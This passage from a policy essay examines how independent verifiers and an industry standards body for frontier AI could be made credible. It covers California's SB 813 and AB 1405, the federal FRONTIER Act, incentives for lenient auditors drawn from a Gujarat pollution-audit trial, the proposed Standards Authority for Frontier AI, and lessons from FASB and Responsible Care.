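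Ball defends this by comparing AI to electricity, arguing that nobody sues a power company when a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. He also worries that, without a scheme like this, judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real standards for AI, in whatever order accidents brought cases to court.

Victims who cannot sue the developer because of this protection may be left with a claim against a criminal who has no money, a drawback that his comparison obscures. Ball notes that only about half of what American tort defendants pay reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under a public scheme for vaccine injuries. But his outline contains no similar fund for people harmed by AI. He also suggests a milder version, in which full protection stops at a set level of damage, such as $500 million. Above that, a court would only presume that the developer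 had taken reasonable care, and the claimant could try to prove otherwise.

Ball expected some developers to look for a lax certifier, so he added a collective penalty. Suppose companies A and B both use the most lenient private certifier, and B's poorly supervised model causes major harm. The commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and both companies then lose their protection. This gives both a reason to avoid a certifier they know to be careless. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

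### How California's bill lost its legal protection

California was the first state to pass a law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), Senate Bill 813, which Fathom sponsored. The bill originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the proposal for IVOs by its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, was at first close to Ball's plan but later moved far from it.

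| Version | Who would oversee the private bodies | What an assessment would do in court |
|---|---|---|
| First version on AI | The state's Attorney General | Give the developer a defence to claims for injury or property damage |
| Second version on AI | The Attorney General | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new commission | No special effect |
| June 2026 | A new seven-member commission, which would also write standards | No special effect |
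| Signed September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency, an existing department | Count as relevant evidence, without deciding the case |

As it stood in January, the bill would still have had private bodies certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists both the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, and the technology trade group TechNet among the bill's opponents. TechNet complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives, which was fair, because the bill no longer offered developers any legal protection.

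The June version had two levels of standard. The minimum standard would have tested whether a system complied with California law, and the advanced standard whether it went substantially further. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced level. In *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that a seven-member commission could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee's analysts suggested more staff or specialist working groups. The final law kept the working groups but dropped the commission and the two levels.

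### What the signed law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

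The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the right ways to measure them. Auditors may be companies, universities, charities or individuals. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The law therefore leaves much of the testing method to the verifiers, although the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

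The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The assessed company may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency's procedures for removing IVOs must cover failings that include misleading statements, conflicts that impair independence, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses.

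Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report covers its methods, changes to its application, and any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. It does not have to include what the IVO found at any company, so a legislator could read it without learning whether a model had failed.

No developer has to hire an IVO, and the law makes no one liable merely for falling short of a standard. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Evidence of a defendant's precautions would usually be relevant in a negligence case anyway, and the clause does not require the auditor to be an IVO. Under the joining condition, then, the law does almost nothing to reduce a developer's expected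 legal costs, so a developer that hires an IVO will probably do so for its reputation or because it expects a stricter law.

That second motive is reasonable. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring yearly independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but welcomed California's laws. Business groups opposing a companion bill, AB 1405, had complained that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and lacked comprehensive standards, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California is now trying to build that profession before requiring anyone to use it.

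### The auditor registry

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, regulates the wider group of auditors from which the IVOs will come. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. These auditors can also seek designation as an IVO, which is an optional mark of expertise.

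A registered auditor must give the client a signed report. It may not accept an audit if a financial or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and it may not stop its employees from reporting wrongdoing. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The legislature weakened one of these rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version only forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An auditor can now apply to work for the developer the day after the report is finished, provided the two have not already discussed it. The general rule against impaired independence may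 cover the worst cases, but it is much harder to enforce than a fixed waiting period.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

In the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a stricter scheme. Their bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license IVOs.

The bill provides for two kinds of check. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to confirm that it had followed the framework. A licensed IVO would assess "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The IVO would judge whether the framework itself was adequate, as Daniel King of the Foundation for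 American Innovation explains in an article supporting the bill. The IVO's assessment therefore avoids the weakness of the initial audits in Google's plan, which a developer could pass by writing an easy framework.

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The IVO would then judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Competent assessors could reach very different answers, since they would have to weigh a small chance of mass death against benefits such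 as faster medical research.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky. In the last case, the IVO would keep its licence if it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was the cause. This would give IVOs a strong reason to record in writing the problems they find.

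The bill, H.R. 9925, went to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in House Energy and Commerce in September. It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so someone could well reintroduce it.

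### Will developers choose the most lenient verifier?

Fathom argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than any legislature could. But a verifier can also win business by being easy to satisfy. The American children's privacy scheme and the credit-rating agencies before 2008 both had this weakness.

A simple model shows when leniency pays. Suppose a strict report raises by r the chance that a developer will take its business elsewhere, and the verifier expects future profits of F from that developer. A lenient report carries a chance p that the verifier will lose its licence, which is worth V. A verifier that cares only about money will be lenient if

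rF > pV

Suppose a verifier has four clients, each worth $25 million in future profits, and a strict report raises the chance of losing one of them by 40 percentage points. Strictness then costs the verifier an expected $10 million. Losing its licence would cost it all four clients, or $100 million, so leniency is more profitable unless it carries more than a 10 per cent chance of losing the licence. With only one client, the licence is worth $25 million and the chance of losing it must exceed 40 per cent. A verifier that depends on a single large developer is therefore the hardest to deter from leniency.

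Ball replies that certification also affects a developer's reputation. Banks and hospitals buying AI systems may want a credible certificate, so a verifier could attract clients by being strict. This would help if buyers could tell strict verifiers from lax ones, but they usually can't, which is why they want a certificate.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own state-approved auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and published the results in 2013.

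The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under the new rules and left the rest under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the auditors' visits, independent engineers remeasured the same pollution at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

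Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many auditors had written down a number just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly for the plants that had not chosen them, so they evidently knew how to audit properly but had been paid not to.

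The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Gujarat's factories also differ from AI laboratories in many ways. But the state had approved these auditors, so the result is a serious warning against relying on official designation alone.

### What would stop it

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of verifier away from the developer. If an authority assigns verifiers, a verifier no longer loses a client by writing a strict report, and r in the model falls to zero. SB 813 does not do this. But random assignment would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted. As a compromise, the authority could give more work to verifiers whose past assessments had held up, so that they competed on accuracy instead of on pleasing the developer.

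Paying verifiers from a common fund would help for the same reason. Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators in a June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its analysis. California's ban on fees that depend on the result is weaker, because a developer that gets a harsh report can pay the agreed fee and hire another verifier the following year.

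If developers keep the right to choose their verifier, lawmakers could at least require them to disclose when they switch. Publicly traded American companies must announce a change of financial auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. Lawmakers could also require an AI developer to give its new verifier and the authority everything the previous verifier had found. This would cost very little and would make it difficult to switch verifiers just to hide a bad report.

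Ball's collective penalty is a less reliable safeguard. Company A may not know how carelessly its verifier is checking company B, and A loses little if another verifier can certify it within weeks. If most of the industry uses the same verifier, the commission may also hesitate to remove protection from all those companies at once. The threat is more credible when a verifier has few clients, but such a verifier also depends more on each client.

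Another weakness of revoking licences after a disaster is that disasters are rare. Suppose careless verification triples a developer's yearly risk of a catastrophe, from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The developer would still have about an 86 per cent chance of going five years without one, and the careless verifier would then look as good as a careful one. The FRONTIER Act is better designed here because the Under Secretary could act on evidence that a model was too dangerous without waiting for it to hurt anyone, although someone would have to find that evidence.

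The engineers in Gujarat did that job, and an authority could have a second team repeat a random sample of AI assessments, though SB 813 does not require this. Some of the work would be easy to check, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported, or whether its filters block a known set of dangerous requests. The hardest judgements can't be checked against a physical measurement, as a chimney's emissions can. If two teams disagree about whether a model could help an expert build a weapon, the authority may not be able to tell which team was careless, or whether either was.

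## Can the body be independent of the companies it regulates?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would, among other things, decide which auditors are fit to check frontier developers. They plan to run it without government oversight. No supervisor could correct its mistakes, so its independence would depend entirely on its own rules.

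### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, published by The Information, reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before 12 September 2026, when Amodei publicly called on developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. They had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the draft executive order for it stalled. The White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

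SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and specify how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have made. The companies' working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, though some of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. The group has also not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

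Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. They could be included later if their models reached a capability threshold that SAFA would set. The membership rules are undecided too.

The group has discussed several people for chief executive, chair and other senior posts. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these people.

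SAFA's founders modelled it on FINRA but have not said what it could do to a member that breaks the rules (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Unlike brokers, who must belong to FINRA, AI developers are not legally required to join SAFA, so an expelled developer would lose only some reputation and perhaps some customers.

The companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft announced in July 2023. Its aims, as listed in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, included safety research and a public library of technical solutions. The Forum describes its work as identifying best practices, advancing research and helping members and others share information. It does not rule on whether a member's model is safe. SAFA is meant to have more power over developers and a more direct role in testing,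 but it is unclear from the reported plans whether it would replace the Forum or work beside it. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would help, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

As of early December, SAFA still appears to be a plan, without a published charter, board or code. Some aggregator sites reported in October that it had formally launched, but the companies' statements do not support this. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported a target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027. In a statement published on 30 November,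 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were still calling for shared safety standards, according to El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

### The White House Accord

The companies have already made some joint promises to the government in an accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump on 29 September. It covers Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

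The accord commits each company to having "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave. The company must give an internal team the power to put these controls in place, and it must hire an external auditor to assess the controls and the team. An independent committee of the company's board must oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

Each company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence. The Cato Institute counts this as an advantage, because licensing tends to be slow and rigid. But companies in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, and that arrangement failed even though the auditors had state approval.

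At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may therefore start work before the company has finished writing the standards it will be audited against. SAFA could certify these auditors later, but the developers will probably have picked them before SAFA exists.

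The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce the accord, because federal law forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC has often used that law against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. Deception would be fairly easy to prove if a developer publicly promised an external audit and never hired an auditor. It would be much harder to prove if the developer hired a lenient auditor, because the accord does not define "robust" and the FTC would have to show that the promise was misleading in a way that mattered to customers.

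The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. Seven years between the order and a serious penalty would be far too long for AI, and the original deception would have come even earlier. The Cato Institute raises a different worry, that nobody has said whether a clean audit would protect a developer from legal action or what penalties the government might use.

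The same law could give SAFA a little outside support. If a developer falsely told customers that it followed SAFA's code, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. But the FTC could do nothing about a developer that followed a weak code.

### Founding terms and board seats

The founders of a self-regulator have the most influence before it opens. They write its constitution, decide who can join, and choose the first directors, who may choose their successors. The Frontier Model Forum's four founders planned to settle its charter, governance and funding themselves, though they promised to consult governments and civil society, according to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*.

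A recognition body could read SAFA's constitution and refuse a certificate if the founders kept the power to dissolve it, veto its decisions or dismiss its directors. It could also require an independent panel to choose the first board, as the British press charter does. But it could not easily find out which stricter proposals the founders had rejected in private, or whether they had passed over a candidate for criticising them.

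The reported candidates show how hard it is to separate expertise from ties to the industry. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, so Christiano would have to leave the Foundation's board to meet any serious test of independence. METR assesses frontier models and could apply to SAFA for certification as an auditor. If Barnes became SAFA's scientific adviser while still running METR, she would be helping to set the test for her own organisation. Both conflicts are easy to see, and easy to remove if the person resigns or is barred from certain decisions.

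Counting independent directors, as FINRA's rules do, identifies only formal ties to the industry. A director who has never worked for a developer may still rely on its engineers to explain every technical question, or may admire its chief executive. A recognition body could ask for records of votes and recusals, which would at least show whether the independent directors ever outvoted the industry's. A unanimous record would be ambiguous, because the independent directors might have thought the rules were good or been afraid to oppose the industry.

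Gadinis (2026) thinks that accounting has solved much of this problem, as he explains in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was what he calls a "club". The SEC refused to accept the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over, and its members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a say over appointments but not over the standards. Gadinis describes this as a veto over who sits on the board, but the regulators approve the foundation's trustees, who then choose the board, so their influence over the standards is less direct than he suggests.

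The club wanted companies using its standards to have access to American stock markets, and the reform depended on the SEC's power to grant that access. SAFA's founders currently have nothing comparable to gain from an outside examiner.

### Funding

Hassabis argued in July that industry would probably have to provide most of a testing body's money, because skilled staff and computing power are expensive. Industry funding can influence a regulator even if no company makes a threat. Suppose SAFA had a budget of $200 million, about what Thomas expects 200 engineers to cost, and each of the three founders paid a third. Every director would know that SAFA would lose about $67 million a year if a founder withdrew.

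A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover that gap for three years. A recognition body could require this reserve, long funding agreements and notice before any withdrawal, and it could inspect the accounts. But it would struggle to find out whether directors had dropped an inquiry to avoid annoying a founder before the next funding talks.

American accounting deals with the threat of withdrawal more directly. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body founded in 1973, writes the rules American companies follow in their accounts. It once relied partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and from companies that used its rules. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress changed the FASB's legal position and funding in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002.

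The Act lets the SEC recognise a private body's accounting standards as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain conditions. For example, a majority of its trustees must have had no association with a public accounting firm in the previous two years, and the body must have procedures for updating its standards promptly. The SEC recognised FASB under the Act in 2003. The process resembles British press recognition, except that the SEC also has a supervisor's power to write accounting rules itself.

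The Act also makes publicly traded companies pay for FASB. The SEC reviews the total fee each year, and companies share the cost in proportion to their market value. A company that accounts for 1 per cent of the total value pays 1 per cent of the fee, even if it opposes FASB's latest rule.

The fees appear to have helped, although the evidence is mixed. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count employee share options as an expense. Technology companies fought the plan, the Senate passed a resolution against it by 88 votes to 9, and FASB settled for disclosure in a footnote. FASB made the expense compulsory in 2004, when it had secure funding, even though the House of Representatives had voted to block most of the change. But the accounting scandals had also weakened the opposition by then. Secure funding also doesn't stop companies from lobbying the politicians who control the law behind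 FASB. In 2009, during the financial crisis, banks and members of Congress pressed FASB to relax its rules on valuing assets, and it did so within three weeks of a hostile hearing.

SAFA could not copy FASB's fees without legislation, since only a government can make an unwilling company pay. Even compulsory fees would work less well for AI. FASB collects from thousands of companies, whereas a levy on frontier developers would come mostly from a few large ones, which would be well placed to campaign against it together. SAFA might also have to punish the companies that fund it, which FASB never does because it only writes standards and leaves enforcement to auditors and the SEC.

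### Staff and information

Few people can assess frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. An examiner may hold shares in a former employer or hope to work for another developer. A recognition body could require staff to sell such shares, and Anthropic's stock market flotation in November should make its shares easier to sell than an unlisted developer's. The body could also set a waiting period before examiners join a company they have examined. California dropped such a period for AI auditors.

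These rules would not change how former employees think. Someone who spent five years at a developer may share its view of which risks are serious without wanting to please it. An examiner from a rival developer may be sceptical of the wrong things. Hiring some staff from fields such as aviation safety, security testing and public health would help. A recognition body could check whether the self-regulator had hired such people, but it could only guess how much they had influenced any decision.

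Developers also control most of the information about their own models. A company can give a tester a version of a model with its safeguards on, limit the testing time, or describe an incident as a routine fault. Gadinis notes that METR had a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four developers at once. This was unusually good access, but an outside team still sees much less in a month than the staff who trained the model.

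Anthropic's chief executive now wants the law to require that outside assessors work within AI developers, with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such assessors could read internal messages about a failed test instead of relying on a summary. They might also grow too close to the people they work with every day, so rotating them among companies would be sensible.

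A recognition body could check whether the self-regulator has a contractual right of access to developers' data and staff, how often developers have refused its requests, and whether it may publish findings without their permission. But if a company hid an incident so well that the self-regulator never asked about it, the self-regulator's files would contain no sign of it. Protecting whistleblowers who contact the recognition body directly would be more useful in such cases than another review of paperwork.

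### Power to change the code

An otherwise independent body can lose its independence if the companies it regulates control changes to its code. IPSO enforces a code that it does not control, and Anthropic relaxed a security requirement in the same month that the requirement first applied. SAFA would also decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment. A small change to that threshold could exempt a member's next model without changing the safety rules.

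SAFA's planned work on existing promises carries a similar risk. Developers' frameworks differ in strictness, and negotiators who must agree on one interpretation may choose the version that every member already meets. This would make the code more consistent but remove any pressure on the strictest company to stay strict.

The recognition criteria could require a majority of independent directors to approve each amendment and publish their reasons. They could also stop a looser rule from applying to any model already in testing when the change was proposed, so that a company could not rewrite a test it was about to fail. But a recognition body that does not regulate AI would have difficulty judging the substance of a change, such as whether a new threshold weakens a test or corrects one that had produced false alarms. It would need its own technical advisers, and it would have to recruit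 them from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

### Responsible Care and the value of sanctions

The chemical industry tried a code without serious penalties after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. At the end of the 1980s, the main American trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Companies reported their own progress, and in the early years the association did not expel members for failing to follow the codes.

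Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in a study published in 2000. They used the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government, covering roughly 3,600 factories owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the releases by how dangerous each chemical was, then compared each factory's total with what they would expect from a factory of its size and type. Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies, and after the programme began they improved no faster and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry code is hard to make effective without explicit sanctions.

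Companies chose whether to belong, so the comparison may reflect other differences between members and non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

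The difference may come from who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours and is less visible. If this is right, an AI code would be most likely to prevent problems that hurt the developer directly, such as theft of its model weights. It would do less about risks that fall mainly on outsiders, where independent enforcement is needed most.

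Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other industry programmes in 2003. A forestry programme that could expel members for breaking its rules attracted relatively clean companies, but Responsible Care attracted relatively dirty ones. A credible threat of expulsion can therefore improve a scheme before anyone is expelled, by discouraging companies that only want its good name from joining. But in 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies that had promised American environmental officials to police themselves were less likely to keep the promise if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. They were more likely to keep it if inspectors watched them closely.

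These studies support giving a self-regulator real penalties and close inspection, and they give little reason to expect much from SAFA without either. A recognition body could check that penalties exist and ask why the self-regulator had not used them. The Press Recognition Panel accepted that Impress had never issued a fine. A stricter recognition body could reopen a sample of closed cases and ask whether a reasonable board would have left the companies unpunished.

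### Why the public might accept an industry body

The public may have other reasons to reject a body that passes all these checks. Political scientists such as Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt trace an institution's legitimacy to the people it represents, the fairness of its procedures and the results it achieves.

SAFA is weakest on representation. Three companies are designing it, and people who might suffer from a failure have no reported part in the work. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who gets to write them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial reason to object, but his question still needs an answer. The Cato Institute, which broadly supports the White House accord, makes the same point about smaller developers that were not represented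 when the six companies signed.

Fair procedure would be easier to provide. SAFA could publish draft rules, answer public comments, accept complaints from people outside the industry, and explain its decisions. None of this requires a new law, and a recognition body could check all of it. Good results would be more persuasive but would take years to appear, so SAFA would at first have to rely mostly on its procedures and its choice of participants.

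The best argument for an industry-led body is that the companies know the technology and have already built many of the controls needed. Gadinis cites Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once led the company to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He also argues that the European Union's AI Act largely copied companies' own controls. On this view, SAFA would give outsiders a written standard to inspect companies against, which they now lack, and could do so while Congress is still debating. A shared standard might also influence the courts, since judges often consider an industry's normal practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, though they need not accept it as good enough.

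Critics can reply that a weak body may be worse than none, because it gives politicians a reason not to create a stronger one. IPSO had this effect in Britain, where ministers cited it when they repealed section 40. The danger would be greatest if SAFA looked independent but had no way to punish its founders.

Amodei, one of those founders, has partly conceded the point. According to El Balad, he said in November that the voluntary steps the companies agreed in late September were not enough and that only law could make every developer comply. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants government agencies or licensed independent organisations to audit models, and the government to have the power to halt the development of a dangerous one. SAFA could still supply draft standards and technical staff under such a law. Its founders would make this more likely if, before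 the first directors took their seats, they wrote into its constitution a duty to submit to an outside examiner as soon as a legislature created one.

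## Can the body be independent of the government?

A legislature could make SAFA more independent of its founders by creating an outside examiner and giving developers a legal reason to submit to it. The government would then have something it could threaten to take away. The argument goes like this:

1. Firms will not follow a demanding voluntary code unless they gain something from it.
2. The most valuable gains, such as protection from lawsuits or permission to sell a product, usually come from the state.
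3. Whoever grants an advantage can threaten to withdraw it.
4. The state can therefore put pressure on any self-regulator that has real authority over its members.

The British press scheme fits this argument rather too well. Ministers have little to threaten Impress with, and Impress has no national newspapers.

Whoever grants an advantage cannot always easily threaten to withdraw it. Members of Impress have had protection from exemplary damages since its recognition in October 2016. Only Parliament can repeal this, so a minister who disliked one of Impress's rulings could not suspend the protection. Section 40, by contrast, needed a minister's order to take effect, so for more than seven years after the recognition a single minister could issue or withhold the order. The danger to a body's independence depends on how many people have to agree before an advantage disappears, and on whether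 they have to act in public.

Firms that don't join a scheme can also come under pressure, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June 2026, so the important question is how much pressure a scheme would add.

### Incentives that do not come from the state

Some private incentives are strong enough to make businesses follow a standard. Shops follow the card industry's data-security standard because Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require it by contract, and few shops can afford to stop taking cards. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for the companies that rent out computing power to refuse any developer outside the scheme. But the largest of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also build AI models or own shares in developers, and a joint refusal to serve an outsider could break antitrust law.

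Insurers could also insist on membership. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures American nuclear plants, requires them to belong to the industry's self-regulator. However, federal rules require the plants to carry property insurance, so part of the incentive to join still comes from the government.

Insurance works less well for catastrophes because an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. Suppose a developer has one chance in a thousand each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and carries $1 billion of cover. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so even an accurate premium would reflect only a thousandth of the risk.

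Governments can also pressure the insurers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. But an appeals court later held that the regulator was immune from paying damages, so the ruling may do little to deter other officials.

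Customers are perhaps the best private source of pressure, since an official would struggle to change the purchasing rules of thousands of banks and hospitals. Thomas would start with federal departments instead, because the president could tell them to buy only from developers that meet the body's standards. That would be quicker, but officials would then control the incentive, and they can change their minds about a supplier at any time.

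### How officials could apply pressure

| Channel | How officials could use it | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Choose friendly directors or veto critics | An independent appointment panel, staggered terms, dismissal only by the board | Outsiders cannot easily correct a board that chooses badly |
| Budget | Cut or delay money | A levy or funding agreement lasting several years | The legislature can change the levy |
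| Recognition criteria | Rewrite the tests so that a disliked regulator fails | A two-thirds majority for changes, as in the press charter | An ordinary law can still remove the incentive to join |
| Threats of legislation | Promise a harsher law unless the body changes course | Publication of the threat | Nothing stops a legislature from carrying it out |
| Licences and contracts | Punish a member for following the code | Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal | Courts often defer to officials on national security |
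| Informal requests | Ask the body privately to delay or approve a model | A public record of contacts with officials | Officials can telephone the companies instead |

A supervised SRO leaves officials more of these channels than a recognition system does. Under Thomas's proposal, the supervising agency would approve the budget and could veto board candidates and edit the rules. He wants Congress to limit the edits to subjects listed in the law, which would stop an agency from using a safety body to police a chatbot's political opinions, for example. A determined agency could still get around this limit by describing many things as safety.

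Threats of legislation are harder to condemn, because making laws is a legislature's job. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits or let officials suspend dangerous systems, according to Tam's *United States*, though none had passed by late November. Developers who improve their code to head off such bills are responding to a public threat that applies to all of them. This is quite different from an official privately linking one company's export licence to one decision by the self-regulator. The self-regulator's best protection against that kind of pressure is to publish the conversation.

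Officials can also steer companies without openly threatening them. CNA reports that officials and the signatories of the voluntary White House accord agreed a timetable under which each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January. A self-regulator that took over this work would inherit the practice of agreeing deadlines with the White House.

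### The charge of state control

The British newspapers that refuse recognition say it would amount to state control. Inforrm published a reply that the Press Recognition Panel is further from politicians than the Judicial Appointments Commission, which selects judges in England and Wales. This is true of appointments. The Lord Chancellor, a minister, can reject the commission's choice of judge for the High Court and above or ask it to reconsider, but no minister can do either to a candidate for the Panel.

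The comparison with judges is less convincing once Panel members have been appointed. Judges hold office until they retire, the law protects their salaries, and long custom discourages ministers from pressuring them. Panel members serve fixed terms in an organisation that has existed only since 2014. Ministers also left the Panel with little influence over the national press by never bringing section 40 into force, whereas they cannot make the courts irrelevant by neglecting them.

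Publishers have a better argument about the recognition criteria than about who sits on the Panel. Politicians agreed the criteria in 2013, so the state decided what kind of regulator would give its members a legal advantage. This gave the state real influence over the terms of press regulation, but well short of control, since the Panel cannot judge an article and any publisher may stay out.

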